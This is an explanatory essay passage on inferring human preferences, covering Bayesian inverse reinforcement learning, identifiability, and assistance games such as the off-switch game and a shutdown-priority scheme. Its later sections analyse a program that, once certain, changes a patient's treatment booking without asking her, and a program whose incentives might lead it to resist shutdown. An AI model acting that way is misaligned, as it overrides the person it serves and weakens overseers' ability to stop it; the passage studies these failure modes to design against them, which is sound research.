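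The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these included humour, emotional depth and suspense. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that could use only these dimensions and compared it with one that used ten random combinations of features. 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. Some participants saw what the model inferred from each choice, such as a love of suspense, and could remove or correct it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model predicted choices it wasn't fitted to.

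| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Participants also remove wrong inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Participants also correct the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The dimensions suggested by the language model therefore contained useful information about what matters to people. Random combinations are an easy benchmark, but the ten dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions in which the options varied most. The language model supplied only the list of dimensions, which was the same for everyone, while each person's weights came from their own choices and corrections. This is much safer than having the model guess a violinist's u. The method can still predict poorly for someone who chooses films for a reason that isn't on the list.

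The film experiment also shows that people may prefer a profile that doesn't predict their choices any better. Participants who could remove inferences preferred the resulting summary of their tastes by an average of 1.07 points on a six-point scale, but their feedback didn't improve the predictions. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers tuned the model's settings for the accuracy test after participants had seen the summaries. People may like a description they helped to write, whether or not it is accurate. But the summary could also reflect what they want better than their choices do, as when someone who wants to watch more serious films keeps picking comedies.

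## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour instead of asked for?

Interviews take time, and the way a doctor or a program asks a question can change the answer. But behaviour is often already on record, such as which treatment each of a hospital's past patients took or what a shop's customers bought. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would explain such records, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour.

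Inferred preferences can be useful in themselves. A poker program, for example, might work out how much an opponent values money or likes certain hands. A program can also watch an expert to take over the task, which researchers call apprenticeship learning. Learning the expert's reward function carries over better to new circumstances than copying the expert's actions. Suppose a patient whose utility for partial recovery, u, is 0.9 took the drug when surgery worked 70% of the time. If a new technique raises this to 95%, a program that copies her will choose the drug again, while a program that has learned her u will switch to surgery.

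### From actions to a posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each action as evidence about the reward function R. They start with a prior over reward functions and assume that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | state, R) is proportional to exp(α × Q(state, action, R))

Q is the expected total reward from taking the action and then choosing as well as possible, and α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. With two options and no later decisions, this is the Bradley-Terry model with α equal to 1/T. Multiplying the prior by the probability of each observed action gives the posterior, up to a constant factor.

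Suppose again that u is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4, and that α is 10. If a patient knows the odds and the hospital sees her take the drug, the probability that u is 0.9 rises to 0.95, just as it did when she said she preferred it.

Behaviour is often consistent with several explanations. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the choice. A single best guess would hide this ambiguity, so they keep the whole distribution over possible rewards.

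The prior can include what we know about the type of problem. If most states hardly matter, it can concentrate on rewards near zero. If the expert is trying to reach a goal, it can favour very high and very low rewards. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior that links the rewards of similar states, because it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

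The program needs only the mean of the posterior to act on the expert's behalf. The expected total reward of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so averaging it over all reward functions gives the same result as calculating it once with the average reward. In the treatment example, the mean of u is 0.87, so the program chooses the drug. A patient who is unsure of her own u can use the same shortcut. It fails for both the patient and the program when they could learn more before committing.

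The program usually can't calculate this mean exactly, so it estimates it with a random walk through possible reward functions that spends more time on the more probable ones. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk settles quickly if no reward exceeds roughly 1 divided by the number of states. Dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't change the best policy, so they consider this restriction harmless, but it does change the choice model. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 makes the expert's choices look almost random unless α is multiplied by 1,000, and then the proof no longer gives a useful limit on how long the walk takes to settle.

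In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards substantially more accurately than an earlier algorithm and found better policies. One simulated expert had nearly finished learning the task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both were fairly competent, so the results don't show how well the method works for people who make large mistakes.

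The method also assumes that the expert isn't exploring and doesn't change policy over time. This rules out the patient who takes the drug for a year to find out whether she minds a partial recovery. She would do that whatever her u is, so her choice should leave the probability at 0.5. A program that assumed she wasn't exploring would raise it to 0.95.

### The same choice with a different belief

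So far the program has assumed that the patient knows the odds. If she thinks surgery works only 35% of the time, she has a good reason to take the drug even if she would mind a partial recovery a lot. The table shows what the program should infer when she takes the drug.

| Chance of success she believes in | Chance of taking the drug if u = 0.9 | Chance of taking the drug if u = 0.4 | Probability that u = 0.9 afterwards | Mean of u |
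|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 35% | 0.996 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the mean of u is below 0.7, so a doctor who knows the real odds should recommend surgery, even though all the patient has done is choose the drug.

If her beliefs are unknown, the program can put a prior on them too. Suppose she is equally likely to believe 70% or 35%, whatever her u is. Her choice to take the drug is then evidence for both explanations, since the probability that u is 0.9 rises to 0.74 and the probability that she holds the pessimistic belief rises to 0.64.

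Watching her make the same choice many times wouldn't separate them completely, because in this model her choices depend only on the difference between u and the chance of success she believes in. A patient with a u of 0.9 who believes the chance is 70% behaves exactly like a patient with a u of 0.55 who believes it is 35%. Even if we know α and see a thousand choices, we learn only that the difference is 0.2.

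Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the opposite inference, from a known utility function to beliefs. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one can work. An experimenter varies the probability that the factor is present and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only if the factor is present and B only if it is absent, and the agent switches to A when the probability reaches 40%. If the agent cares equally about every cure, it must think A is 1.5 times as effective as B under the right conditions, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. But if its utility function is unknown, it might instead think the treatments are equally effective and care 1.5 times as much about curing patients with the factor.

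Richens and Everitt used this trick to prove a theorem about recovering an agent's causal model from its choices, and they too assume the utility is known. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour alone is impossible, even in principle, without further assumptions.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observer knows how the world works and that the expert plans with the same model. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also treats the probabilities of each action's outcomes as fixed, except in an appendix that infers them as well. Even if a hospital learned the true probabilities, it still wouldn't know what its patients believed them to be.

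The hospital could separate the two by explaining the odds to the patient and seeing whether she still wants the drug, or by offering her a choice with odds that are easy to understand, such as one that depends on a coin toss. The second option is close to a standard gamble, so the hospital would again be asking for her preferences instead of inferring them from her behaviour.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

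Even if the observer knows what the expert believes, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include one that gives every state the same reward, because it makes every policy equally good. In the treatment example, if the patient never makes mistakes, taking the drug is consistent with any u from 0.7 to 1.

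Assuming that the person sometimes makes mistakes reduces the ambiguity. Under the exponential model, someone who doesn't care about anything would choose at random, so consistent choices make it unlikely that the person doesn't care. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often still fit equally well, even with infinite data. They work out what remains unknown for several sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action.

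Suppose a patient can start a course of physiotherapy and later complete it or quit. One reward function gives her 1 for completing the course and nothing otherwise. Another gives her 0.4 for starting and 0.6 for completing, but subtracts 0.4 if she quits. She gets the same total under both functions whatever she does, so they predict the same choices, including the same mistakes. One function may have a higher prior probability, but no record of her behaviour would change their relative probability.

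Whether this matters depends on how the program will use the answer, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse. The two functions lead to the same advice about the course as it is. They can lead to different advice if the clinic might close before anyone can finish, because starting a course that is then interrupted is worth nothing under the first function and 0.4 under the second. Similarly, whether u is 0.75 or 0.9 matters only once the patient can have an operation that works 80% of the time.

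### Preferences and mistakes

The exponential model also assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. Behaviour alone can't confirm this. Suppose a patient who knows the odds takes the drug on 88% of occasions. Three explanations fit equally well:

- Her u is 0.9 and α is 10, so she usually picks what she prefers.
- Her u is 0.5 and α is −10, so she usually picks the worse option.
- She has a habit of accepting whatever the doctor mentions first, which is the drug 88% of the time, and her u could be anything.

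We can't rule out the second explanation just by preferring simple theories, since it differs from the first only in the value of u and a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann made this kind of argument about irrational agents in general. To separate someone's preferences from their mistakes, an observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

A reasonable reply is that we already know a lot about people. Hardly anyone consistently picks what they like least, so an α of −10 should get a tiny prior probability. I think this answers the second explanation well but the third less well, because people often follow habits and suggestions. The observer could test for a habit by having the doctor mention surgery first. Statements, complaints and later regrets are also evidence, but the observer needs assumptions about how honest and accurate they are.

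The third explanation also raises the possibility that the behaviour reflects no preference at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how likely this is, by comparing two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows rules that link inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal, perhaps with random errors. Both descriptions start with a probability of 0.5, so if the observed behaviour is three times as probable for agents as for devices, the probability that the system is an agent rises to 0.75.

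Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path. Both kinds of description fit a thermostat about equally well. A program that plays Go is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of numerical settings. In a grid world, Orseau and colleagues compare four goals with about 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. The conclusion depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, so they call it subjective.

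### Letting the person decide

If a program can't be sure what someone wants, it can leave some of the decision to them. An assistance game models this situation as a program and a person who share one utility function, which only the person knows. The program aims only to satisfy the person's preferences, which it learns about from her behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game of this kind, the off-switch game, to study when a program would let a person stop it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) develop a version in which the person first tells the program some of her preferences. The program estimates her utility function from these preferences with a Gaussian process. It then carries out a new plan, does nothing, or proposes the plan and lets her accept or refuse it.

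In the treatment example, suppose the patient has booked surgery and a program could change the booking to the drug. It can make the change, leave the booking alone or let her choose. If she makes errors, she follows the exponential model with the α shown in the table. (Benavoli and colleagues' model of errors has a slightly different formula.)

| What the program believes about u | Her errors | Change to the drug | Keep the surgery | Let her choose |
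|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.9 | None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| It is 0.9 | α = 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| It is 0.9 or 0.4, with equal probability | None | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| It is 0.9 or 0.4, with equal probability | α = 10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| It is 0.9 or 0.4, with equal probability | α = 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern. If the person makes no errors, letting her choose is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes errors and the program is certain of her utilities, letting her choose is never the best action. If she makes errors and the program is uncertain, the best action depends on how likely her errors are and how much the program still has to learn from her. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deferring to someone who makes errors, as the last row shows.

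The first result holds without accurate probabilities or a common scale for the utility functions. A person who makes no errors gets the better option under every utility function she might have, so the program doesn't have to weigh one function against another. If she can make errors, the program needs both, because it has to compare what she would gain by choosing in one case with what she would lose in another.

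The program stops deferring once it is certain, whether or not its certainty is justified. If it is sure that u is 0.9, it will change the booking without asking, even if her u is really 0.4 and she loses 0.3. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give only a single best estimate of a person's utilities.

They tested this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom made 30 comparisons with some errors. A program that used only its best estimate never let the person decide. Three programs that kept some measure of uncertainty did let the person decide, and they differed fairly little even though two used rough approximations. The simulated errors exactly matched the programs' error model, so the result supports the theorem but provides little evidence about real users.

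### When deferring stops being worthwhile

The more a program learns about someone, the less reason it has to let her decide. Suppose it considers u equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4, and then sees her, with an α of 10, take the drug. If the same decision comes up again, choosing the drug for her is worth 0.874 and letting her choose is worth 0.866, so one observation is enough for the program to choose without asking her.

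This is correct if she knew the odds. But if she thought surgery worked only 35% of the time, the probability that u is 0.9 should be 0.62 instead of 0.95. Giving her the drug is then worth 0.71, while explaining the odds and letting her choose is worth 0.80. If the program treats her belief about the odds as a preference, it assigns too much probability to one estimate of her utilities and stops asking her questions when a conversation would still help.

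The guarantee also fails when someone who makes no errors has a false belief. Suppose the program has the correct values for her u (0.5) and the success rate of surgery (70%), but she still believes the rate is 35%. If the program lets her choose, she will take the drug and get 0.5 instead of 0.7. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which Garber and colleagues had raised, but leave a solution to future work.

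They argue that a program should learn directly how much a person values each action, without trying to separate her beliefs from her tastes. The program then doesn't have to assume what she believes, but it may copy her mistakes. If her u is 0.4, she values the drug at 0.4 and surgery at 0.35, so a program that learns these values will give her the drug. If it could separate her belief from her u, it could calculate that surgery is worth 0.7 to her.

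Asking may also lower utility. If each question lowers the patient's utility by 0.12, the program in the third row of the table should leave the surgery booked, because letting her choose adds only 0.10. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking lowers utility at all, a program that is certain of her utilities will never ask, even if she makes no errors. They advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalise the program for communicating.

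What the program proposes matters too. One strategy they examine picks the plan the person is most likely to accept. They call it "corporate" because a company that charges for each use would profit from a long series of small improvements. Suppose u is known to be 0.9 and the patient makes no errors. In place of surgery, she would accept either the ordinary drug, worth 0.9, or an improved drug that cures 10% of patients and gives the rest a partial recovery, worth 0.91. The corporate strategy ranks these proposals equally, although the second is better for her.

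In this game the person has no reason to mislead the program about her preferences, because it uses what she says only to help her. Benavoli and colleagues expect this could change with several people or programs, whose interests may conflict.

### Choices between options she can't compare

A patient with incomplete preferences may choose as if she were making errors even when she isn't. Suppose a violinist values the alternative to surgery at u = 0.4 as a musician, but at u = 0.9 as a parent who wants to avoid having no recovery at all. Surgery is worth 0.7 from either point of view, so she can't say which treatment is better. If she is forced to choose, she might weigh the two points of view differently from day to day, and her choice could change as a result.

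Suppose the weight on her view as a musician averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. She takes the drug only when the weight is below 0.4, which happens about 19% of the time. A program that assumes a single utility function would model her choices as a mild preference for surgery, with frequent mistakes in choosing. Yet she would always choose a surgeon with a 70% success rate over one with a 60% rate, because the first is better from both points of view.

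Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who resolves such conflicts in this way looks to the program like someone who makes errors. The earlier result then implies that a program certain of her utilities will never let her decide. They apply this to the training of language models, where people usually have to say which of two answers is better and can't call them incomparable. They say this makes the current procedure "flawed from the start".

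That seems too strong to me. The result about never deferring applies to programs with no uncertainty, and would still apply if people made ordinary mistakes. A program that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer after forced choices, though less often than it should. Forced choices also don't show that the violinist's two points of view conflict, and ordinary noise wouldn't explain that conflict.

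Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options and to learn a separate utility function for each point of view. If the person makes no errors, then no action is better from every point of view than letting her choose. This doesn't guarantee that the program will let her choose, because when her points of view disagree, all three actions may be incomparable, and the program then needs another rule to pick one.

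### An instruction that outweighs everything else

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a program that should shut down when a person tells it to, keep running when she doesn't, and otherwise do its job well. Assuming that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, they prove that the program can meet all these aims only if the value of shutting down depends on her instruction. One way to do this is to add a fixed bonus to the utility of whatever she instructs, whether stopping or continuing.

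The bonus has to be larger than anything the program could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth between 0 and 1, a bonus of 5 is large enough for four tasks but not for five, which together could be worth as much as the bonus. No finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. But an infinite bonus would give every obedient action the same infinite value, so the program couldn't rank good ways of doing its job above bad ones.

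The program therefore uses two utility functions in strict order. It first compares actions by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. If outcomes are uncertain, such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, so no single utility function can represent them.

Strict priorities have a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. A program with an absolute rule against killing couldn't drive to fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think an instruction to shut down is easier to handle because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave open how to build strict priorities into a real system.
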